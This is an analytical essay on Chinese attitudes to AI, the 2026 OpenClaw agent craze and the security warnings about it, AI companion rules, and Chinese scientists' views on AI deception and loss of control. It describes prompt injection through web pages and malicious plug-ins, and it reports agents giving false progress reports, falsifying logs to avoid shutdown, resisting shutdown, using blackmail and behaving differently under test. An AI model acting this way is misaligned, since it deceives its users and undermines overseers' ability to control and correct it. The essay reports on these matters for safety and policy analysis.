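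Over the same years, the Pearl River Delta, near Hong Kong, grew rich, with its economy expanding almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. As some people rose quickly and others fell, many concluded that those who failed had been lazy or unskilled. Officials described the changes as inevitable and told people to seize new opportunities. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush at every opportunity because they believe that there won't be another and that nobody will help them if they miss it.

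Qian traces this behaviour through several later crazes. Around the year 2000, people crowded into stadiums to shout English phrases, and in the 2010s they rushed to learn programming. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI, and in 2026 thousands queued to have an AI agent called OpenClaw installed. A person in this frame of mind would readily agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, but might mean only that it is too risky to ignore. Qian cites survey figures in which 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs.

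Unlike simple enthusiasm, this account helps explain why some Chinese employees use AI at work without trusting it, and why anxiety about keeping up rose in the academy's surveys while optimism fell. Qian is also right that the usual questions are a poor guide to motives. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that what people think, feel and do about something can all differ. In their database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, the vast majority were about what people think.

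The link to the layoffs is weaker. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand are also among the most optimistic countries in the Ipsos survey, and they never had mass layoffs from socialist factories. Fast growth and useful new services could explain optimism in all four countries. Many Chinese respondents are also too young to remember the 1990s. The average age in both of Ge and colleagues' Chinese samples was about 32. Parents may have passed the lesson on, and Qian thinks it spread from the north-east to all of society, but no poll has tested this.

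The academy's data also show that fear of falling behind does not by itself predict who learns about AI. In 2023 more than 60% of respondents said they were actively learning about it, but the keenest were the young and the well educated, who were less anxious about falling behind than older people and those without degrees. The more anxious groups may have lacked time, money or confidence.

Qian does not claim that the enthusiasm is false. People can find AI useful and also feel they have no choice about using it. Nobody knows how much of the approval each feeling accounts for.

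### A question that could separate hope from fear

A better survey would remove the penalty for staying behind and see whether the enthusiasm survives. Pollsters could ask half of their respondents, chosen at random, how much they would like to use AI at work next year. They would ask the other half:

- "Suppose that people in your line of work who did not use AI kept the same pay and prospects as people who did. How much would you like to use it next year?"

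People who enjoy AI or find it useful should give much the same answer to both versions, but people who fear being left behind should want to use it less if they can safely start later. The difference between the two groups of respondents would then measure how much that fear pushes people to use AI. Because each person sees only one version, respondents can't easily guess what the pollsters are looking for.

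Some people would struggle to imagine such a workplace, and the question covers only their own jobs. Qian distinguishes believing that AI is good for the country from expecting to gain from it personally, just as many people accept the 1990s reforms as painful but necessary for the nation. A poll should therefore ask about the two separately. It should also include Americans and Indonesians, because fear of falling behind at work is not unique to China and the theory depends on that fear being stronger there.

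### Who answers, and what they can say

The surveys don't represent all of China. The academy sampled from the 560 million adults in cities who use the internet, which leaves out most of the country. Ge and colleagues recruited their Chinese respondents in Beijing, though these came from various regions. The KPMG study was online, and Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. Such people tend to like AI more. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites research in which being male, young and educated was strongly associated with positive attitudes, while national culture played a secondary role. The KPMG researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. That is reassuring, but the adjustment can't show the views of villagers and pensioners whom the survey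 didn't reach.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. This habit could raise the Ipsos figure for benefits and the students' 80% and 85%, all of which count people who agreed. But it would also make people agree that AI makes them nervous, and in China fewer than half did. It can't explain the students' answer on cooperation, which they gave by disagreeing with a statement. If the habit affected that result, the true figure is higher than 60.7%. It also can't explain why Chinese respondents rated control as less important than Americans did, although a reluctance to use the ends of a scale might explain part of that gap.

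"Trust" is harder to deal with. Qian notes that a person who trusts AI could be trusting the technology, its answers, or the opportunities it will bring. A Chinese translator has to choose between words such as 信任 (*xinren*), which suggests confidence in someone, and 信赖 (*xinlai*), which adds the idea of depending on them. The KPMG study reduces the problem by using questions about particular acts, such as relying on AI's output. Ipsos also reports that people now trust AI more than they trust humans, especially in China. Ipsos has long asked whether people trust AI not to discriminate and whether they trust other people not to. If the claim comes from those questions, it may reflect low trust in people as much as high trust in AI.

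Censorship could lead respondents to hide opinions that they think are risky. The students had some reason to be careful, because they collected their payments through WeChat, China's main messaging app. Yet they ranked surveillance, a sensitive subject in China, first more often than any other AI risk. They seem to have felt fairly free to say what they thought, at least when the question didn't mention the government. For more sensitive questions, pollsters can use a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of the respondents get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it.

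No survey method can undo the second effect, which is on what people know. If censors remove posts about crashes of self-driving cars, a respondent may sincerely say they worry little. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 that could show how much such information matters. In it, 635 Chinese adults from an online panel each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post on the social network Weibo about a risk of AI. The risk was either visible or invisible, and the warning came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Participants rated their trust in AI before and after reading, and reported how much they feared it.

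Zhang released the raw data in June 2026 and described the design but not the results. Each of the twelve combinations had only about 53 people, so the experiment may miss small effects. If a short warning from a scientist or an official noticeably lowers trust, Chinese confidence in AI may partly reflect how rarely people see such warnings.

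## The OpenClaw craze and the rules on AI companions

In the spring of 2026, thousands of people in China began using OpenClaw, an AI agent. Agents carry out tasks on a computer or phone instead of only answering questions. Users gave OpenClaw access to their files, inboxes and passwords while one government body after another warned them about it, and this behavior is more revealing than answers to a poll.

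The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* that it works with a separate AI model, which the user chooses and connects. OpenClaw supplies instructions for breaking a goal into smaller steps, links to email, calendars and messaging apps, and a memory of what the agent has done. Users can add plug-ins called "skills". The agent is only useful if its owner lets it read files, open accounts and run commands.

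### Raising lobsters

OpenClaw's logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users called setting up and training an agent "raising lobsters" (养龙虾). On a Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people took their laptops to Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where engineers were installing the program for free. Others paid 50 to 300 yuan for remote installation or about 500 yuan for a visit in person, according to Cheng (2026) in *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products*. Within days, people were also paying 199 yuan to have it removed, as Guiyang Evening News reported in *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026).

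Gordon saw students, retirees and office workers in the Shenzhen queue, and Qian's essay in Asterisk also mentions housewives. In Xiamen, Huang Yanyan, who had moved from property into AI, announced a talk on OpenClaw and expected 30 people. About 200 came, including parents with children, business owners and students from other cities. Huang told the local Strait Herald (*突然爆火的AI“龙虾”*, 2026) that people used to queue outside sales offices to buy flats and now queued to ask about lobsters.

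Companies and city governments encouraged people to use OpenClaw. China's big cloud providers all offered OpenClaw or a version of it, and Tencent added a "Clawbot" to WeChat. The Longgang district of Shenzhen offered up to 10 million yuan to "one-person companies", whose founders hoped to use agents in place of staff. Wuxi, near Shanghai, offered up to 5 million yuan for OpenClaw projects in robotics and industry.

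Nobody seems to have surveyed the people in the queues, so their motives are uncertain. Qian calls OpenClaw the "last bus" of 2026. Wang Yubo, who runs a one-person company, told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that many people installed it out of curiosity or anxiety, without a clear need. In an article on the news site Huanqiu, one reporter tried to calm that anxiety with the subheading "Not raising lobsters for now won't make you obsolete". But some users had practical reasons. Su Kui, the founder of a small Beijing company, held off because of security concerns until a demonstration persuaded him. He then set up two agents for about 60 yuan a month, and said that paying users grew three- to fivefold.

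The entrepreneur Fu Sheng, who broke his leg skiing over the Spring Festival, raised his OpenClaw "lobster" from bed. According to Xinmin Weekly, he showed it to 550,000 livestream viewers. It updated a website in two minutes and told his WeChat contacts, and so many people visited that the site went down. Fu said that anyone who could talk could raise a lobster, and that if they couldn't explain what they wanted, the problem was theirs. Officials took a similar view that responsibility lay with the user.

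### The warnings

The first notice came on 5 February, before most people had heard of OpenClaw. The industry ministry warned of "relatively high security risks" through its vulnerability database, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In the Chinese wording reported on Huanqiu, the warning applies only to copies left on their default settings or configured badly.

On 8 March, as the craze was trending on Weibo, the state news agency Xinhua introduced its WeChat readers to OpenClaw and attached a risk warning, as reported in Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026). Two days later CNCERT, the national team for cyber emergencies, issued a fuller notice, which called the default security settings "extremely fragile" in the translation by Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*. The full text, in Huanqiu's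 *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* (2026), lists four dangers:

- **Hidden instructions.** An attacker plants a command in a web page. The agent reads the page, takes the command for an instruction and gives away its user's system keys.
- **Misread intent.** The agent misunderstands what its user wants and permanently deletes emails or important production data.
- **Malicious plug-ins.** A skill steals keys or installs a back door, so that a stranger can operate the computer.
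- **Software flaws.** Attackers exploit known vulnerabilities to take over the system.

The third danger was already common. The security firm Snyk found critical problems in 13 percent of the skills on two popular platforms, according to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026). A Chinese government centre found malicious code in 336 of 3,016 skills. CNCERT told users to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, protect their passwords, keep logs, install plug-ins only from trusted sources and apply updates. Most of these measures protect against outsiders, though isolation also limits the damage if the agent misunderstands an instruction, and logs record it.

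The industry ministry's database added "six dos and six don'ts" on 11 March, a date given in Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). Agent providers and security firms helped draw them up. The central rule is "least privilege", which means giving the agent only the permissions a task requires. A person should also confirm important actions, such as deleting files, sending data or changing system settings.

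On 17 March the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, used the public's lobster joke in the title of its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (安全养殖手册). Judging by the summary in MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026), its advice was much the same: least privilege, encryption, activity logs and an isolated environment. The ministry added a warning about a danger to society, that criminals could hijack agents to spread disinformation and commit fraud. Six months later the minister, Chen Yixin, put social stability first in his essay on AI.

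The warnings reached far beyond specialists. The manual got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's notice more than 100,000 times. The forwards are better evidence of concern than the views, since people interested only in the lobster jokes had little reason to share a report about network security.

Following the advice was harder. The industry ministry told users to inspect a skill's code before installing it and to run the agent in a container or virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer. A retiree who had needed an engineer to install the program would have struggled to do either. On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association issued separate recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).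 These recommendations moved some of the work to people able to do it. TC260 also drafted a practice guide covering the agent from installation to removal.

### Could the agent act against its user?

Most of these warnings are about people who exploit a poorly secured agent by planting instructions, poisoning plug-ins or hijacking it. CNCERT's second danger can arise without an attacker, but even then the agent makes its mistake while carrying out its user's request.

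A notice to factories comes closest to describing a disobedient machine. The national research centre for industrial information security wrote that OpenClaw was very prone to exceeding its permissions, "ignoring the operator's lawful instructions" (无视操作员合法指令) and issuing wrong or abnormal commands on its own. The notice, in Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026), warns of stopped production lines, wrecked equipment and accidents. It uses the word *shikong* (失控, loss of control) three times, about control systems and production. But the centre blamed flaws in how OpenClaw manages permissions and did not suggest that the agent had aims of its own. Its remedy was to deny the agent system-level access in principle and keep it off the network that runs the machinery.

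In the finance passage of its six dos and six don'ts, the industry ministry applied the word *shikong* ("lose control") to the agent itself. It warned that, in an extreme case, an agent without an emergency stop might lose control and place one order after another. It recommended human review and a circuit breaker, which stock exchanges also use to halt trading.

Press stories went a little further. The People's Daily Overseas Edition reported that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at the American company Meta, watched an out-of-control (失控) lobster delete more than 200 emails. It also described how Sun Xuefeng, a chief executive, asked his agent to build an online forum, received reassuring progress reports and in the end found only empty folders. A researcher who studies AI deception would want to know why the agent reported progress on work it had not done. Sun concluded that he had not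 learned how to use the lobster, not that it was unreliable.

The newspaper drew the same lesson from what it called the "lobster paradox": the more people want the agent to do, the more permissions they must give it, and the greater the risk. It wrote that the agent's value depends first on its user's security awareness. A Tencent Cloud security manager told the paper that the risk did not come from the technology itself. He had some interest in saying so, because Tencent was selling both agents and protection for them.

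Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, said a good agent should be "an honest risk communicator" rather than a flashy program that can do anything. He did not say how anyone would check whether an agent is honest.

TC260's 90-page report on agents is better evidence of official thinking, since its readers are engineers. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the committee sorts the risks by what an agent does (perceiving, planning, remembering and acting) and identifies 11 threats, with measures against each. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread between systems. But the measures also include "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints" and "system intervention mechanisms", which, according to the newsletter, suggest some concern about losing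 human control.

That reading is reasonable but not the only one. Limiting an agent's autonomy also helps if a criminal hijacks it, and people need a way to intervene when software simply breaks. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, belongs to TC260's new working group on AI safety, so it knows the committee well but may also read its own concerns into the committee's work. The report shows that TC260 wants to build control into the agent rather than rely only on users being careful. The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, and version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has an appendix on agents.

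Other Chinese institutions have studied misbehaving agents more directly. In February, a month before the queues, a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, although its first results for 2026 covered more ordinary matters, such as whether agents on phones and other devices refuse unsafe tasks. Researchers at a Beijing university and the state-owned company China Mobile put ten models in situations where only a harmful act would complete the task, and eight misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some agents that saw signs of an impending shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers designed the dilemmas to provoke such behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an OpenClaw agent would misbehave in everyday tasks such as sorting someone's email.

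People close to the government were therefore familiar with the idea of an agent working against its user, but officials hardly raised it with the public. They may have seen no need to, because a user who gives an agent few permissions and approves its important actions has some protection whether the trouble comes from a thief, a misunderstanding or the agent's own goal.

### Virtual partners

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on a different kind of product, AI companions that talk to people as friends, relatives or lovers. The rules took effect on 15 July. With these products, the person rather than the machine may get out of control, by coming to depend on a companion. This can happen without the companion breaking down or disobeying. A virtual boyfriend who is always patient and available works exactly as his makers intended, much like Lili, the obedient robot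 wife in Wei Yahua's 1981 story.

The agencies had published a draft in December 2025, and AI Safety in China compared it with the final text.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All "human-like" AI | Only "continuous emotional interaction"; tutoring bots and productivity assistants are exempt |
| A user in danger, for example one with suicidal thoughts | A human must take over | The company must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
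| Protection of minors | One "minor mode" | Several modes for different ages, with parental consent for users under 14 |

The agencies thus dropped the draft's requirement that a person take over from the chatbot in a crisis, which was its most literal form of human control. According to the newsletter, companies would have struggled to meet such demands at scale. A popular service would need trained staff at all hours, and software good enough to identify which conversations they should join. The duty in the final rules is cheaper to meet, but it may leave a suicidal user talking to a chatbot while the company tries to reach a relative.

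The agencies became stricter about children. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or other virtual intimate relationships. They also may not generate content for minors that could lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, produce extreme emotions or encourage bad habits. Yet the agencies also added childcare to the list of uses they want to encourage, alongside care for the elderly. A company that makes a companion for small children must therefore make it engaging without letting it become a substitute parent, though a lonely child may still see it as one.

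Adults can still have virtual partners, and many may want them, since Ge and colleagues' Chinese respondents preferred an AI with feelings. The OpenClaw warnings had relied mainly on users, but for AI companions the agencies put most of the duties on companies. This makes sense because someone who has become dependent on a companion will find it hard to restrict it.

### Promoting and restraining at once

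Officials were divided over OpenClaw by level of government and by task, so the split was not simply between an excited public and a worried state. Wuxi offered money for using OpenClaw in industry in the same month that the national centre told factories to keep it away from their control networks. *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026) mentions the support from Hefei and Shenzhen alongside the hazards. A commentator praised the craze for bringing technology to people who cannot code, even in a China Daily article headlined *Security calls for safe-clipping 'lobster' claws* (2026).

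The government was stricter about OpenClaw on its own computers than on private ones. Bloomberg reported on 11 March that officials had warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing it on work devices. Some universities forbade its use for research data and administration, and a few told staff and students to remove it. Private users received only advice. The People's Daily Overseas Edition called this approach "tolerant and prudent" (包容审慎), neither banning the tool nor leaving it alone. The rules on AI companions take a similar approach, and between the draft and the final text the agencies renamed the second chapter from "service regulation" to "service promotion and regulation".

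Many users were also cautious. They forwarded the warnings, put the agent on a spare computer or paid someone to uninstall it. Many of them lost interest in less than a month because running their own agent took too much time, skill and money, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). The official warnings may have had little to do with that.

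## Chinese scientists and scholars on extinction, control and living with AI

Some of China's most senior scientists openly discuss the danger of an AI agent with aims of its own, which officials barely mentioned in their long warnings to OpenClaw's users about thieves and careless settings. Andrew Yao (姚期智), the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, expects capable models to deceive people. Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), who has briefed the Politburo on AI, worries about systems that improve themselves. Zeng Yi (曾毅) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Other Chinese experts think such dangers are real but distant, or suspect that the way Americans talk about them serves American companies.

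### Deception, self-improvement and extinction

Yao is known for his work in the theory of computation, where researchers can often prove that an algorithm will give the right answer for every possible input. In July 2025 he pointed out that there is no such guarantee for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, according to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. Developers train a large model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, then test it on a sample of the situations it might encounter.

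Testing is useful only if a model behaves the same way outside the test, and Yao doubts that it will. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said in June 2025. If he is right, a good test result doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a deceptive model could produce the same result.

That remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. The quotations are good evidence of what Yao and others have said, but not of how many of their colleagues agree.

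Some experiments support Yao. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, lists several in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (CAICT, 2026), a report on AI safety governance. OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials, even though researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. In a scenario where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was about to be replaced, it resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs. Other models behaved more safely when they were being tested than when they weren't. Like the Chinese tests of agents, these scenarios were designed to provoke bad behavior, but the results show that passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

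Zheng, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai three months later that AI was starting to improve itself. He said that once AI controls its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that a company or country that hurries AI into use may gain a temporary strategic advantage, but will probably understand and supervise its systems less well.

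The second point matters more for policy because it attributes loss of control to competition as well as engineering. Concordia AI noted that Zheng had not spoken publicly about this kind of risk before. It is not known whether he raised it with the Politburo.

Zeng gives the strongest warnings. He told the Security Council that there is a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In a 2024 interview he said that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. People destroy anthills to build on the land, not out of hatred for the ants, and Zeng reported a common view that a superintelligence would compete with humans for resources. In April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that there was still no scientific evidence of a practical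 way to keep superintelligence safe.

Zeng acted on this view in 2023 by signing two international appeals, the pause letter and a statement on the risk of extinction. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University also led a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. In it, they and about 40 other experts proposed a system of governance centred on the UN, in which countries would share early warnings and, if they found a catastrophic risk, suspend experiments and stop deploying models.

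Zhou Hui (周辉), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to give the State Council, China's cabinet, the legal power to order such a halt. His proposed "safety valve", summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, would let the council temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk technologies. Zhou cites scientists' warnings about superintelligence, but he also wants strict conditions to prevent officials from abusing the power. He admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

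### Zeng's symbiotic society and Zhao's objection

Zeng is also one of the main Chinese advocates of living with superintelligent machines. The two positions are consistent because he doubts that people could control such machines by force.

In a 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues discussed "superalignment", OpenAI's name for the problem of getting an AI that is much cleverer than people to do what they intend. One approach is to have weaker supervisors train and check the stronger system. They thought outside supervision would not be enough as the gap in ability widened, so they proposed adding a second layer inside the AI. This would be an understanding of itself and others that lets it feel or model empathy, work out what people want and put their well-being first without being told. They called the combination "super co-alignment".

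In ordinary alignment, the machine adapts to people. The "co-" in Zeng's plan means that people also have to adapt, which is unusual. They keep the final decision and go on checking and correcting the AI, but as the two sides learn about each other, they work out together the values and rules of a "sustainable symbiotic society". People would therefore have to accept that some of their present values might change, and that a machine might help change them.

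This is an attempt to give superintelligence a reason to protect people, which Zeng told the Security Council it lacked. It has two serious difficulties. Nobody knows how to tell empathy from a good imitation of it, and if machines deceive their testers, as Yao expects, they could fake empathy too. It would also be hard to know whether people had changed their values for good reasons or because a cleverer party had persuaded them. In Hao Jingfang's "Humanity's Island", the citizens ruled by Zeus are perfectly content with their new values.

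Scholars at Fudan University have a more legalistic version of the same hope. They want people to stop thinking of humans and machines as opponents and to sign ethical contracts with robots. Software would monitor "ethical friction" between the two, and when their rules conflicted, it would suspend the matter until people had discussed it and decided. Humans would make the final decision, which makes the arrangement easier to accept but less like a contract between equals. But the scholars are writing about superintelligence, which would be the stronger party, and the contract would only be useful if it had some reason to keep it.

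Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, objects to the step on which Zeng's plan depends. Zhao is best known abroad for his work on *tianxia* ("all under heaven") as a model of world order. In essays on AI since the late 2010s, he has argued that a machine becomes a threat to humanity's existence when it becomes self-aware, because it can then reflect on the rules that people gave it and reject them. In his view, being better than people at particular tasks does not by itself make a machine such a threat. He sees no good reason to create a self-aware machine. Giving it human desires and values would not reassure him, since people have treated one another terribly.

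Zeng wants a machine to have a sense of self because he thinks it needs one to care about others, but Zhao fears this would allow the machine to refuse. Neither can point to an example, and there is no agreed test for self-awareness, so developers who followed Zhao's advice might build a self-aware machine without noticing. A ban on self-aware AI could also miss much of the danger. The o3 model kept running after researchers had told it to allow a shutdown, which was a problem whether or not it was self-aware.

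### A medium-to-low priority

CAICT sets standards, evaluates models and runs the safety pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024, so its priorities affect what engineers work on. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report with a method for ranking risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they are, and how mature the technology behind them is.

According to Concordia AI, risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems have high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries have medium priority, because they are common but do relatively little harm. Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI have "medium-low" priority. CAICT rates their severity as very high, but considers them unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

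A ministry's think tank has good reason to spend most of its effort on current problems. In the same report, CAICT describes its tests of 15 Chinese coding models, in which people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. Almost a tenth of the models' output could have done real harm without any changes. CAICT can measure that problem and ask companies to fix it.

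But the method is flawed for dangers that are both severe and slow to prepare for. It ranks a risk lower while the technology is immature, so the risk can rise in the ranking only as the technology arrives, when there may be little time left to prepare. Yao's guarantees, if they are possible at all, would take years of research.

The ranking also depends on what CAICT means by loss of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first, a system fails to work according to its rules or people's wishes, and in the second, people lose their ability to operate and manage it. The first already happens, for example when a "lobster" AI agent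 deletes emails against its owner's wishes. CAICT's low estimate of likelihood makes sense only for the second.

CAICT's staff do not all describe AI's dangers the same way. Its president, Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), warned in July 2025 that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the November report left such weapons out. The January 2026 report, which lists the shutdown and blackmail experiments, has a more alarmed tone than the November one. Its four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. They discussed failures of "value alignment" (价值对齐失效) and technology going out of control. On the last pages they write that AI may exceed human intelligence and even become self-aware, and that it is highly uncertain whether its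 behaviour would stay consistent with humanity's core interests. They call the period that follows 人机共生, human–machine symbiosis. Zeng uses the phrase for a goal, but they use it for a stage in which people will have to redraw ethical boundaries and rebuild social rules under great strain.

Zhou Bowen (周伯文), who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, avoids ranking present dangers against future ones. His "45-degree law" holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. In 2025 his laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with warning signs and red lines for dangers including self-replication, strategic deception and AI that does its own research without control. They also tested 18 leading models against it. Safety and capability have no common unit of measurement, however, so no one can disprove a developer's claim to be on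 the line.

### Five joint statements

Several of these scientists have also signed statements with foreign colleagues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yao convened the first meeting with the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤), a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua. The dialogues are unofficial, so signatories cannot commit their governments.

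Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to a Cold War conference of scientists that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema has a stake in the comparison because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped host the Venice meeting.

The first four rows of the table are based on the texts and signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

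| Meeting | Main danger | Main proposals | Signatories based in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | "Uncontrolled frontier AI development" | Coordinated research and governance | 4 of 19 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power or deceives; weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks | Red lines for developers | 13 of 24 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophic risks that cross borders | Emergency agreements, safety assurance, research on verification | 11 of 31 |
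| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | Safety checks by developers, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design | 15 of 32 |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups | Testing before release, access controls, screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Yao and Zhang Yaqin took part |

The Oxford phrase is vague in both languages. "Uncontrolled" (不受控制) describes the development of AI, so the signatories could have meant that companies were developing it recklessly, that people might lose control of the machines, or both. In Beijing they were much more specific. They wanted to prohibit AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators, along with AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The heads of Zhipu AI and of ByteDance's research department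 signed the Beijing statement, as did Zeng and Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who had chaired the science ministry's expert committee. According to the organisers, Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement in a private meeting with the scientists the next day.

In Venice the group shifted its focus from prohibitions to preparation. It called AI safety a "global public good" (全球公共产品), something that benefits every country but that no country will fund adequately on its own. The signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist.

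The Shanghai statement expressed the most alarm about AI itself. The signatories wrote that some existing systems had shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier statements had mostly placed such behaviour in the future. Yao, Zhang, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying (傅莹) signed. So did Sam Bowman of Anthropic and two people from CAICT, Hu Naying and Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute. Four months later CAICT published the report that ranked loss of control in AGI as a medium-to-low priority. The two documents are compatible, since today's models can resist their makers without being able to escape them, but they give very different impressions of what CAICT's experts think.

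The London statement came out of a meeting the scientists held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement is about people who use AI as a weapon. The signatories expected groups or individuals with minimal resources to gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities within a year, and they thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological attacks to follow more slowly. The statement mentions loss of control once, in the closing paragraph, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead".

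Most of the Beijing red lines concerned what an AI might do by itself, but in London the scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability. Crossing one would trigger testing and perhaps a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They thought delay especially important for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once downloaded. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, so the Chinese participants were asking a lot of their own country's companies.

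The Beijing red lines already covered misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks. Its place in the order changed, and there was good reason for that. In late 2025, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions tested seven leading models on realistic hacking tasks. None could get past real defences, and the researchers concluded that the models were not yet a significant threat. In April 2026, the scientists in London wrote that AI could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

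There may also have been a diplomatic reason, since Washington and Beijing can both see themselves as victims of a terrorist with a powerful model without admitting that their own laboratories are the problem. The scientists did not give this as a motive, though they asked the United States and China in particular to take responsibility for coordination.

This change of emphasis has a drawback, because it put misuse first when developers were making more progress on misuse than on loss of control. In May 2026, a month after the London meeting, Concordia AI reported from its monitoring of leading models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The London group's members would say that misuse was also the more urgent problem.

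The official Chinese translation is close to the English, except that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake" became hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命). This is probably a slip, but Chinese readers were given a lower figure for the money at stake and a much higher one for the lives.

### Chernobyl and the Cold War

The Beijing signatories recalled that scientists and governments had cooperated "in the depths of the Cold War" to prevent nuclear catastrophe. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University think this is a bad model for AI. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025), they argue that people who class AI and nuclear technology together as "disruptive" overlook how differently the two work and cause harm, and that those who picture China and America as the two Cold War superpowers simplify the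 world and ignore everyone else in it.

The second criticism applies to the dialogues, where most signatories have come from China, North America and Britain. The first is less damaging because the Beijing group used the Cold War to show that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger, which could be true even if AI is very different from nuclear weapons.

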